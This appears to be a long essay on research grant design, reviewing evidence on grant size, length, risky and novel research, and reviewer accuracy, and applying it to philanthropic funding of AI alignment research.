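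Fortin and Currie also checked whether researchers whose grants grew in the next four years published more than before, and found no relation. The weakness of this comparison is that they counted papers from almost the same years as the new money, and a student hired in the last of those years would not have published anything yet.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 12,720 university researchers in Quebec. It covered the $8.1 billion in grants they received between 1998 and 2012 and their papers from 2000 to 2013. In health and the social sciences, about 20 per cent of researchers shared 80 per cent of the money. The estimates of b ranged from 0.08, for highly cited papers in the social sciences, to 0.32, for all papers in the natural sciences and engineering.

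Those figures are very low, and they are sensitive to how the data are handled. When Mongeon and colleagues removed statistical outliers, all nine of their estimates rose. For highly cited papers in the natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of 3,142 researchers raised b from 0.24 to 1.22, so the result favors large grants instead of small ones. About a fifth of the full sample had no grants at all. Zero has no logarithm, so the regression must use a small amount in its place, and the choice of that amount can change the slope considerably.

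The best-funded people in the sample are perhaps better evidence than the slopes. The 20 best-funded health researchers received 27 times as much money as their colleagues and published six times as many papers. In the natural sciences and engineering, the top 20 received 40 times as much and published five times as many. These ratios imply that b is about 0.54 and 0.44, respectively. But when Mongeon and colleagues looked these people up, they found that many were deans and heads of department. Some had probably lent their names to applications for research that other people did, in which case the money was less concentrated than it looked.

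American studies mostly also find diminishing returns. Mongeon and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 bioscientists by Nag and others, in which a 10 per cent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 per cent more papers, a b of roughly 0.75. Jeremy Berg, a former director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, found that the output of the institute's grantees levelled off above about $700,000 a year in funding. That is many times the size of a Canadian grant, which suggests that the point at which more money stops raising output depends heavily on what a laboratory does.

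#### Why the estimates may be too low for people who live on grants

None of these slopes isolates the effect of money. The estimate of b is too high if panels give more to stronger researchers, and too low if expensive research needs larger grants to produce the same number of papers.

A less obvious problem is that the grant is only part of a professor's resources. Suppose a university provides $150,000 a year in salary and facilities, and a research council doubles its grant from $30,000 to $60,000. The professor's total resources rise by 17 per cent, from $180,000 to $210,000. If output rises in proportion to total resources, it also rises by 17 per cent, and b estimated from the grant alone will be 0.22. The 0.22 in two cells of the table above could therefore arise without any diminishing returns.

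The low figure is still the right one for a donor choosing between professors, because the university will keep paying their salaries whatever the donor does. It could be badly misleading for a donor supporting independent researchers, who have no such salary. Cutting an independent researcher's grant from $100,000 to $50,000 would halve their total funding, and many would have to take another job.

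The studies also measure money per researcher rather than money per grant. A $1 million grant to an organisation with ten researchers amounts to $100,000 each. Diminishing returns are a reason not to give one person $1 million, but they are little help in deciding whether to fund ten people through an employer or separately. Mongeon and colleagues argue that scientific output depends mainly on the number of people at work. A donor who agrees should compare options by how many good researchers each one keeps working.

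### Winning a grant compared with losing one

The study designs that deal best with selection compare grant winners with similar applicants who were turned down. They don't measure b, because they compare winning a grant with not winning it, but they give some idea of what an ordinary grant adds.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the standard NIH grant. They found that winning led to about one additional publication over the next five years, according to the review of earlier work in Heyard and Hottenrott's *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020). That is a small return on a grant that pays for several years of laboratory work.

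The most likely explanation is that many rejected applicants found other money, either by revising and resubmitting their proposals or by applying to another agency or a charity. Suppose winners receive $1.5 million and rejected applicants find $1 million elsewhere. The comparison then measures the effect of an extra $500,000, so one extra paper should be weighed against that amount rather than the whole grant. The small estimate is still useful to the NIH because it describes the effect of approving an application. It does not show that biomedical research would be almost unharmed if everyone lost the funding.

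Heyard and Hottenrott's own results, from Switzerland, fit this explanation. They analysed 20,476 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2019, matching winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar records and proposal scores. Winners published about one extra article in each of the three years after funding, or about three in total, compared with one over five years in Jacob and Lefgren's study. The foundation is by far the largest source of external research money for Swiss universities, so rejected applicants there have fewer other sources of funding. The two studies also differ in methods and fields, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

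Payne and Siow, whose work Heyard and Hottenrott also summarise, took a third approach that needs no comparison with rejected applicants. They studied money that reached American universities through congressional politics, which has little to do with scientific merit. An extra $1 million produced 10 to 16 more articles, or one for every $60,000 to $100,000. A standard NIH grant is much larger than that, so Jacob and Lefgren's low figure probably reflects how easily rejected applicants replaced the money more than how little funding achieves.

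Philanthropic funding for alignment looks more like the Swiss system. If more than half of it comes through one organisation, as Ben Todd estimated, a rejected applicant has few other places to apply, so a grant should make more difference than an NIH grant does. But alignment researchers can also take well-paid jobs at AI companies, where they may continue the same research with better equipment.

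The return on a grant also depends on who receives it. Heyard and Hottenrott found larger effects for younger researchers and for those at the very end of their careers. Among the earlier studies they review, Arora and Gambardella found that US grants in economics raised the output of young researchers but had no measurable effect on those between five and 15 years past their doctorates. Arora and others found that Italian biotechnology funding had the strongest effect on the best groups, which supports concentrating funding. Young economists and leading biotechnology groups may both have had more ideas than they could pay for.

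### Work that small grants cannot buy

Some research produces nothing until spending passes a threshold. If a dataset costs $20 million to build, forty separate groups with grants of $500,000 each will not build it. The formula with a constant b cannot describe this, because output stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

Focused research organisations are temporary nonprofits with a full-time team and a single technical goal, usually a tool or dataset that is too large for a professor's laboratory and unlikely to make a company any money. They typically spend tens of millions of dollars over about five years. Even Fortin and Currie, who favour small grants, accept that the Human Genome Project was worth doing as one large project.

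The Canadian evidence has little bearing on these organisations. Mongeon and colleagues left out grants from the national fund for research infrastructure, and Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had received one. Both teams measured money for students, supplies and fieldwork. Counting the builders' papers would also undervalue a widely used tool, because it would miss the tool's benefit to many other people.

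Some alignment work needs large or long grants. A method that makes a small model more honest may fail on a large one, and finding out requires training or at least modifying a large model. Software for testing AI agents safely has to work reliably before anyone else can use it. If a donor spread the same money over many short stipends, researchers would study many small models but would not learn whether their methods work on large ones.

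Still, almost any organisation can describe its budget as the minimum for success. A donor can test this by asking what the applicant would deliver with half the money. If it would deliver about half as much, the budget is not a minimum, and the usual case for smaller grants applies. If it would deliver nothing, it is usually worth first funding a cheap pilot of the part most likely to fail.

### What AI use now costs per researcher

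A person with a laptop could once do a good deal of alignment research for little more than the cost of living, but spending at frontier companies suggests that this may be changing. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, or six stipends of $100,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day, which would be nearly $6 million a year.

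Grants to individuals are small beside these figures. The Long-Term Future Fund's median grant of $25,000 would cover ten working days of AI use at the OpenAI median, and nothing else. Thinking Machines Lab's grants, worth up to $50,000, come as credits on a platform for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The same amount in cash would cover about 21 days of AI use at the OpenAI median. Thinking Machines Lab suggests using the credits to study whether safety training survives later tampering, or when training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave more widely. The credits may be enough for such projects, but they don't meet the needs of a researcher who wants AI agents to write code and run experiments all day.

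Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, and its grantees can also apply for computing and for office space in San Francisco or Berlin. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Foresight prefers to fund computing and automation rather than large team budgets. That preference makes sense if AI can do work that once required staff. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of the time on complex code for running models.

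The $600,000 figure overstates the handicap in one respect. OpenAI's researchers do not pay list prices out of their own budgets, so they have good reason to use agents even for tasks of little value. Someone with a fixed allowance will spend it on the most useful tasks first. If the benefit of AI use followed the earlier formula with b at 0.6, an allowance of $50,000 would give 22 per cent of the benefit of $600,000 for 8 per cent of the cost. Nobody has measured b for AI use, but the benefit of each extra dollar probably falls as spending rises.

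Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, what $600,000 buys today would cost about $46,000 a year from now. But use is rising even faster. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the doubling is in dollars. This growth cannot last long, since doubling every month for a year would multiply spending about 4,000 times.

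A donor should therefore ask whether a project needs a particular level of performance or needs to keep up with the labs. Checking whether a known monitoring technique works on a dozen open models needs only a particular level of performance, so it gets cheaper every month. A project that aims to reach a result before a lab working on the same problem with the newest models has to keep up, and a stipend with a few thousand dollars for computing will not be enough for that.

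Computing costs also raise the best size for a grant. In the earlier example, fixed costs of $80,000 gave a best size of $200,000. If a project also needs $120,000 of AI use before it produces anything, the fixed cost rises to $200,000 and the best size to $500,000, so the same budget supports fewer than half as many people. Sharing computing among several grantees would avoid some of this increase, because they rarely all need it in the same month.

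### How long a grant should last

Grant length is hard to study separately from size because longer grants tend to be larger. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) examined 222,041 grants to leading American research universities between 2000 and 2012 and found that grants lasting one year longer were worth about $500,000 more on average. Long, small grants were rare, with fewer than 1.5 per cent of the grants lasting more than six years and paying less than $1 million.

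Myers and Tham got around this by asking professors about imaginary grants. They surveyed 4,175 research-active professors at about 150 American universities, in fields from engineering to history. Each read about a grant with a randomly chosen amount, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a randomly chosen length, between two and ten years. The professors then picked, from five options, the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research.

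Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of professors choosing to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36 per cent. On average, it had no clear effect on the share who would pursue riskier projects, but it raised willingness to take risks among tenured professors (those with permanent posts) by about seven points more than among untenured professors.

Myers and Tham found solid evidence that larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects. The evidence that larger grants made them less likely to try new directions is weaker. That effect is small, at about five points between a grant of $100,000 and one of $2 million, and is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of effects tested, although people sometimes use it to argue that small grants encourage exploration. Changing grant size by 15 to 30 per cent, the range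 funders normally consider, would alter any of these choices by only one or two points.

In a second exercise, the professors were given the value of a shorter grant and named the value at which a longer one would be equally attractive. They would give up only about $50,000 of an average $780,000 grant for an extra year. This may help explain why MIRA, the NIH award that offered scientists more time but less money, got a mixed reception.

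Only about 3 per cent of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, but respondents closely resembled other professors in funding and publications, and a statistical correction for who replied made little difference. A more serious limitation is that respondents were predicting what they would do with hypothetical funding. People may not know how they would behave with seven years of secure funding, particularly if they have never had more than three. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that lengthening a professor's grant from three years to four will change the research much.

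The evidence could point either way on whether longer grants would make independent researchers bolder. They have no tenure, and the untenured professors in the survey did not become bolder when offered more time. But an untenured professor faces a promotion decision whose date doesn't depend on the grant, while an independent researcher's main deadline is often the end of the grant itself, which a longer grant postpones. The survey also found that people who dislike risk, or who have trouble raising money elsewhere, valued time more. Many independent researchers fit that description, and would probably give up more money than a professor would for a second year.

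Grant length affects who applies as well as what recipients do. A parent with a mortgage usually cannot leave a job for a six-month stipend, though someone with savings and no children can. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than how recipients behave. A funder that offers only short stipends may never learn which experienced people would have applied for longer ones.

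Short grants do have one advantage, which is that the funder can stop supporting a grantee sooner. Suppose half of all new grantees will produce three useful results a year and the other half one, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Two-year grants yield an average of two results per grant-year. If the funder instead gives everyone a one-year grant, during which each grantee loses a month to reapplying, and renews only the better half for a second year, the average is about 2.2. If the funder cannot tell who is doing well and renews half at random, the average drops to 1.9, which is worse than with two-year grants.

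The gain from a short first grant depends on how much the funder can learn before deciding whether to renew it. If a project needs 18 months, the funder can fund the full period at the start, or agree with the researcher on an earlier result worth judging, such as a working experimental set-up.

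## Risky research: what it yields and why panels avoid it

A funder that decides after a year whether to renew a grant will tend to keep people whose work was likely to succeed within a year. Many scientists complain that funders favour such work too heavily and should support riskier projects. "Riskier" may mean that a project has a high chance of failure, that it uses unfamiliar methods, or that its possible outcomes range widely, from worthless to extremely valuable.

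A project can be likely to fail, unfamiliar or important without being all three. A mathematician who makes the tenth attempt at a famous problem with standard tools will probably fail, but the approach is familiar. A biologist who applies a little-known statistical method to routine data is trying something unfamiliar, but little depends on the result. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives historical cases. In the late 1970s, the science behind making insulin with recombinant DNA looked sound, but the work was hard to carry out and a rival team might finish first. Early researchers in cancer immunotherapy faced much more doubt about whether the idea could work at all. The Human Genome Project promised great benefits and was very likely to succeed, so valuable research need not be risky.

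A wide spread of possible outcomes can be an advantage, though a high chance of failure is not one in itself. A failed project usually costs no more than its grant, while a success can be worth many times that. Suppose an expert scores finished projects and counts any score above 80 as a breakthrough. Conventional projects average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and unusual projects average 45 with a standard deviation of 20. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 conventional projects will be a breakthrough, compared with 1 in 25 unusual ones. A funder who cares mainly about breakthroughs should prefer the unusual projects, which produce about 30 times as many despite their lower average.

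### A portfolio of long shots

Suppose a safe grant always produces 1 unit of value, while a risky grant of the same size has a 2 per cent chance of producing 60 units and otherwise produces nothing. The risky grant is worth 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 units on average, so it is the better choice for a funder who wants the highest expected total. But a funder making 20 risky grants has a 67 per cent chance of no success (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), and one making 100 still has a 13 per cent chance.

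| Number of risky grants | Chance of no success | Chance of beating the same number of safe grants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 13% | 60% |
| 500 | Less than 0.01% | 67% |

A donor who can afford only 20 grants need not avoid risky ones for this reason. If other donors are making similar bets, the field benefits from any success, whoever paid for it. But the donor will struggle to learn whether the bets were good. If each grant has a 2 per cent chance of success, there is a 13 per cent chance that 100 grants will all fail. If each has a 1.5 per cent chance, that rises to 22 per cent. The donor therefore can't learn much from 100 failures about which figure is right. Yet at 1.5 per cent the risky grant is worth only 0.9 units, less than the safe one.

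The break-even point is a 1 in 60 chance of success, and nobody can estimate a project's chances that precisely from a proposal. So a funder needs to believe that success would be worth far more than 60 safe grants, or that the odds are well above 1 in 60.

The figures also assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. A hundred alignment projects might all depend on future AI systems being built much like present ones, and one change in technology could then make them all useless. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of no success would stay at 98 per cent however many the funder supported. Risky grants should therefore go to projects that rest on different assumptions about future systems.

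### What novel papers and grants achieve

Researchers cannot observe the odds a project faced when it began, so most studies of risk measure novelty instead. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 articles from 2001 in all fields. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave higher scores to pairs from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of the articles contained a new pair. They classed articles scoring in the top 1 per cent of their field as highly novel.

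Over 14 years, highly novel articles had citation counts 15 per cent more dispersed than those of comparable articles with no new pairs, and 40 per cent higher odds of reaching the top 1 per cent by citations. If the usual rate is 10 in 1,000, that means about 14 in 1,000. The result supports the idea that novel work has a wider spread and more breakthroughs, but four extra breakthroughs per 1,000 articles is a modest gain. It would disappear if novel projects produced 29 per cent fewer articles for the same money. Wang and colleagues could not check whether they do, because the data cover only published articles and leave out projects that failed before publication.

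Recognition also came late. Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely from the fourth year onward. Moderately novel articles had a clear advantage only after at least nine years. Much of the recognition came from other fields. The articles also appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (a measure of citations to a journal's recent articles) 18 per cent lower than expected. A funder who judged grantees by three years of citations would therefore tend to drop the people doing novel work.

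Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, measured novelty at an earlier stage. They analysed 170,000 grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH, and the 920,000 papers that came from them between 2008 and 2016. They used software to score each grant by how unusual the topics in its summary were compared with those of grants the same agency had made in the previous two years. The most novel 10 per cent of grants were more likely than other grants to lead to papers in the top 10 per cent by citations, and they led to about as many papers overall.

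Zhuang and Acuna say that a paper from a fully novel grant would get twice as many citations as one from a fully incremental grant. This exaggerates what a funder could expect, because it compares the two ends of their scale and its baseline is the figure predicted for a paper in a journal with no prestige, from a grant worth no money. The estimated gains are 47 citations for NSF papers and 17 for NIH papers. The NIH gain is small compared with the unexplained variation, which had a standard deviation of 116 citations.

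A recent study of education research found much weaker effects. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) linked 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020 to 84,519 publications. They measured how much each proposal's wording differed from that of earlier awards in the same NSF division. They estimated the effect of funding by comparing researchers who had received their first award with others who would receive one later. They then tested, for three outcomes in each of four divisions, whether that effect depended on the proposal's novelty.

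Only one of the twelve results was statistically significant. In the division that funds research on learning, more novel proposals were followed by fewer citations per paper. If novelty had no effect, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 46 per cent of the time. When Gao and colleagues compared the most novel 30 per cent of projects with the least novel 30 per cent, the novel projects generally did better in three of the four divisions. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and the first is very imprecise. In graduate education, for example, the effect on citations could be anywhere from −111 to +110 for each unit on the novelty scale.

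#### Why the studies disagree

The three studies disagree most clearly about journals. Wang and colleagues found that novel articles tended to appear in less prominent journals, while Zhuang and Acuna found that novel grants led to more papers in prestigious ones. One likely reason is that every grant in the second study had already satisfied a panel, which may have approved only the unusual proposals that looked especially strong. Another is that a topic absent from the last two years of grants may be just becoming fashionable. Papers on such a topic would get into good journals and be cited quickly, even if their ideas were fairly conventional.

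Gao and colleagues measured average citations, but the case for risky research rests on rare successes. A set of projects can have an ordinary average and still produce more breakthroughs. Gao and colleagues also excluded anyone who had received more than one NSF award, which probably removed some of the people whose first project had gone best. Their study gives good reason to doubt that novelty improves a typical education grant, but it is a weak test of whether novel grants produce more breakthroughs. Wang and colleagues' study is a better guide on that question because it measured the top 1 per cent directly and followed articles for 14 years.

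### How panels treat novel and risky work

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers respond to novelty. They helped run a competition at a US medical school for research ideas on endocrine-related disease, which drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

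Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty with the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical research. A proposal was novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a large difference given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. But scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and fell among the most novel fifth.

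In an earlier version of the analysis, which the Innovation Growth Lab summarises, proposals ranked 4.5 percentiles lower for each additional standard deviation of novelty. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this penalty.

The experiment is weaker evidence about novelty than its design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may simply have been worse. Their estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which they had full information about the proposal and its author. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may be only about ten. Random assignment does support their other finding that reviewers gave scores about one point lower to proposals closest to their own expertise, probably because specialists notice more faults.

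Azoulay and Greenblatt studied real funding decisions on a much larger scale. They checked which of 103,164 R01 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 the NIH renewed. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the original grant. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| Measure of risk | Fall in the renewal rate | Fall as a share of the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
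| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts earlier research | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A change from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The penalty was larger for novices and in novel areas of research. If reviewers held risky grants to a higher standard, the ones they renewed should do better afterwards. Azoulay and Greenblatt found some sign of this in patents, which cited papers from the riskier grants more often after renewal. This suggests that the NIH was turning away some risky grants as good as the safer ones it renewed, though patents are only one kind of benefit. The penalty could still be justified, since a public agency may reasonably want steady results.

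In the same data, novel grants were more likely to be renewed. This result and that of Boudreau and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The NIH grants had already passed one panel, so extremely novel proposals were probably scarce among them, and most may have been in the range where reviewers reward novelty. Renewal reviewers can also look at results, which aren't available for a first application. A funder could therefore have a fair record on novelty and still avoid work whose outcome is hard to predict.

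#### A funder created to take risks

The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, used the council's records to test whether it did so. Applicants who had published risky work were less likely to win a grant than those who had not, especially early in their careers. This was true even among applicants who had also published highly cited work. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, cite a similar finding by Ayoubi and others that scientists in Switzerland with novel records received lower ratings and fewer awards.

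Veugelers and colleagues measured risk by the novelty of an applicant's publications. They changed "risky" to "novel" in the title of the journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025). "Novel" describes the evidence better because their data covered applicants' past work, and someone with a conventional record may still propose a bold project.

They also tested whether winning a grant led researchers to do riskier work. Senior researchers showed no clear change. Early-career winners did more risky work than applicants who lost at the second stage, but not more than other unsuccessful applicants. Those who lost at the second stage are the closest match for winners, so the effect may be real, but the same gap would appear if narrowly losing had pushed them towards safer work. The result for senior researchers suggests that a long and generous grant is not enough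 to change what established scientists do. The HHMI investigators, who did change direction, also had reviewers who encouraged it.

*Novel ideas, bold bets*, a viewpoint article on the news site Science|Business, defends the council's panels by pointing out that their grantees produce a disproportionate share of highly cited work and have won Nobel Prizes. This is good evidence that the panels choose strong scientists, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a panel can choose strong people from among the safer applicants and still miss stronger ones elsewhere.

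#### Reasons for caution

Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers examine why investigators and funding agencies, as well as panels, are cautious. A funder with many grants can absorb failures more easily than a scientist with one, who may lose a laboratory if the grant ends and so may never propose the risky idea. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey in which 78 per cent of people supported by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick funding decisions, said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Agencies have to show results to the politicians or donors who fund them, and a series of failures is hard to defend even when the odds were good.

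Reviewers may also misjudge unfamiliar ideas in good faith. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts interpret a new approach using knowledge they gained from older ones, and that this knowledge becomes unreliable outside its usual range. If so, neither hiding the applicants' names nor adding more reviewers from the same field will help.

### Paying for risky work in stages

A funder can limit the cost of risky projects by paying for a small first stage and deciding later whether to continue. At ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, managers may change or end projects that are under way, so the agency can start work that it would not want to commit to in full.

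Suppose that a full project costs $500,000, of which the first $100,000 pays for a pilot, and that 2 in 100 projects will succeed. Funding 100 projects in full costs $50 million, or $25 million per success. If the funder instead pays for 100 pilots and continues with the 20 that look best, the pilots cost $10 million and finishing the 20 projects costs $8 million, for a total of $18 million. If both of the projects that would succeed are among the 20, the cost is $9 million per success. If the funder stops one of them, the cost is $18 million per success, which is still less than when every project is funded in full. But if the pilots are no better than chance at identifying which projects will succeed, the funder can expect only 0.4 successes for its $18 million, or $45 million per success.

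As with short first grants, the saving depends on how much the funder can learn before deciding. The funder may learn a good deal from a three-month test of whether a monitoring method works at all on a small model, but almost nothing from three months of work on a mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals. Late recognition of novel projects makes this problem worse, because outsiders may still think poorly of a project when the funder decides.

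The threat of termination may also push researchers towards conventional methods, as in Manso's model. A manager who can revise a project can sometimes partly remedy this by redirecting the work after an early failure instead of ending it. The manager must understand the research well enough to tell a useful failure from a pointless one, and such people are scarce in alignment. Small first grants are easier to arrange, and they let a funder start many approaches without deciding in advance which deserves a larger programme. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British government research agency ARIA, describes 15 "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 each for different mathematical approaches to verifying, understanding and controlling AI systems.

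### What changes when the subject is alignment

Novelty is a poor guide to value in a young field. A newcomer's proposal may look original because its author has not read about approaches that others tried and abandoned. The software in these studies would give it a high score even if the idea were bad, because it measures only how unusual a combination of topics is. Funders of alignment research should therefore examine novel proposals more closely, rather than count novelty as a merit.

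Citations are also an unreliable measure of whether a risk paid off, because authors tend to cite what others are already working on. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no clear relationship between introducing new topics and citations over five years, but a positive one for other kinds of novelty. New topics attracted more citations only when other researchers took them up. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), papers that were new only in their results were more likely to reach the top 1 per cent by citations than papers that were new in theory, method and results. A language model classified the papers and made some errors. Still, if citations undervalue the most original work, studies that rely on them will understate what risky research achieves.

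Practical use may be an earlier sign of success than citations. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that novel papers received their first patent citation sooner than other papers, even though scientists were slower to recognise novel work. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a developer adopting a method. A funder could ask about adoption within a year or two, whereas waiting nine years for citations would be useless to anyone who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out.

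#### Grants that do harm

Some alignment projects could do damage, but the argument for funding many different projects assumes that the worst a project can do is fail. A technique for making models follow instructions may also make them more capable and speed up their development. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that safety research can give decision-makers a false sense of security, partly because researchers are inclined to speak well of their own field and possible employers.

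In the earlier example, a risky grant was worth 1.2 units on average, compared with 1 for a safe one. If each risky grant also had a 1 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm, its average value would fall to 1.0, the same as a safe grant's. With 100 such grants, the chance of at least one harmful result would be 63 per cent. A funder can reduce this danger by asking what would happen if a project succeeded but the researchers were wrong about its effects, and by agreeing before the project starts who will decide whether to publish.

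Ending a harmful research programme can be difficult. A reader of *When is AI safety research harmful?* disputes the claim that stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. Once people earn their living from a line of work, they have reasons to defend it, and outsiders may not know enough to overrule them. This is an argument for small first grants with an agreed end date, particularly where a project might make AI systems more capable.

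### A dispute about ambition

People in the field disagreed about these questions in a 2026 online exchange. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Dan Braun, who studies the internal workings of AI models, wished that the median safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems. He wrote that jobs and funding discourage this, and thanked people who had tried ambitious directions that did not work out. He later distinguished two groups he had treated as one: people who give up money and recognition to do research they think valuable, and people who try to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve our ability to guide AI.

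Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, since AI companies push their staff towards problems that matter to the companies now, but he disagreed about funding. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had pursued its theoretical research. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what the people involved could have done instead. He also thought readers of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work appears, were "overall too enthusiastic and credulous about novel ambitious research directions".

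His objection concerns a loss that the portfolio example leaves out. An exciting direction can attract talented people whom the grant never paid, so if it fails, the field may lose far more than the grant. Braun replied that their real disagreement was probably over how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. He named some kinds of interpretability, the theory of deep learning, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) as ambitious work worth the risk. Shlegeris was not keen to encourage more people to take up the last two. The studies of novelty cannot settle this disagreement, because novel work is not always ambitious and they measure success by citations.

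A Coefficient Giving staff member listed about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people focused on the risk of misalignment. That is about 29 per cent of the $140 million that its technical safety team granted in 2025, or about 14 per cent of the team's 2026 total if that reaches $280 million. The staff member did not think this was necessarily enough, and said that Coefficient wanted to spend more. *Returning to ARC*, whose author is going back to lead the centre, also complains that the safety community undervalues ambitious theoretical work.

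Given the $40 million, it is hard to argue that funders refuse to support ambitious work. But we can't tell from that figure how many good proposals they turned down, or how many people never applied. Braun accepted that every direction he had named had some funding. His point was partly about pay. He thought one of the independent researchers he admired could earn more than ten times as much at a lab while doing less ambitious work. A grant can allow such a person to continue, but few donors could match the lab salary.

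Other participants thought the main obstacle was judging the proposals. Ambitious projects often lack short-term milestones, and their proposers often lack experience. One commenter estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them had strong views and favourite research directions. Braun said that, in interpretability, funders ask the leading researchers about far fewer proposals than they could handle. If he is right, a funder could improve its decisions on ambitious work fairly cheaply by consulting these researchers more often, although specialists were the harshest reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment.

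## How well funders choose, and what choosing costs

Braun suggests asking specialists about more proposals, but this helps a funder only if the specialists can tell which proposals will succeed. The worse a funder is at predicting success, the stronger the case for spreading its money across more grants. But more grants require more decisions, and a decision about $50,000 can take almost as long as one about $500,000.

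Suppose a funder has $5 million and 100 applicants, whose ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. It scores them and can give $100,000 each to the top 50 or $500,000 each to the top ten. Let r be the correlation between the scores and true ability, which is 0 if the scores are random and 1 if they are perfect. The top 50 will have an average ability of about 100 + 40r, and the top ten about 100 + 88r.

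If the elasticity of output, b, is 0.6, five times as much money raises a person's output only 2.6 times, and the 50 smaller grants produce more even if funders have perfect foresight. If b is 0.9, the ten large grants produce more once r exceeds about 0.43. That threshold drops to 0.21 if the applicants' abilities vary twice as much. Someone who believes that a few researchers are worth many times as much as the rest can therefore favour fewer, larger grants even if funders choose rather badly.

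Choosing grants also takes evaluators' and applicants' time. If an evaluator's time costs $150 an hour, and they spend ten hours on each application and accept one in three, evaluation costs $4,500 for every grant made. If each of the three applicants spends five days applying, at $400 a day, that adds $6,000. The total of $10,500 is 21 per cent of a $50,000 grant but only about 2 per cent of a $500,000 one.

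The time applicants spend can be the largest burden of a funding competition. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together, they spend more working days than the fellowship pays for. Real applications can take much longer. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian researchers spent about 550 working years preparing the 3,727 proposals that the country's main medical funder received in 2012. Some of that time improves the research, since writing a plan can expose its faults, but most of the proposals were not funded.

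### What reviewers' scores predict

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers, even after they adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. The panels apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

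A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that panels had ranked in the best 20 per cent. Within that group, the scores predicted a grant's productivity poorly. Fang and his colleagues considered this the more relevant test because success rates had fallen as low as 10 per cent, so panels mostly had to choose among strong proposals.

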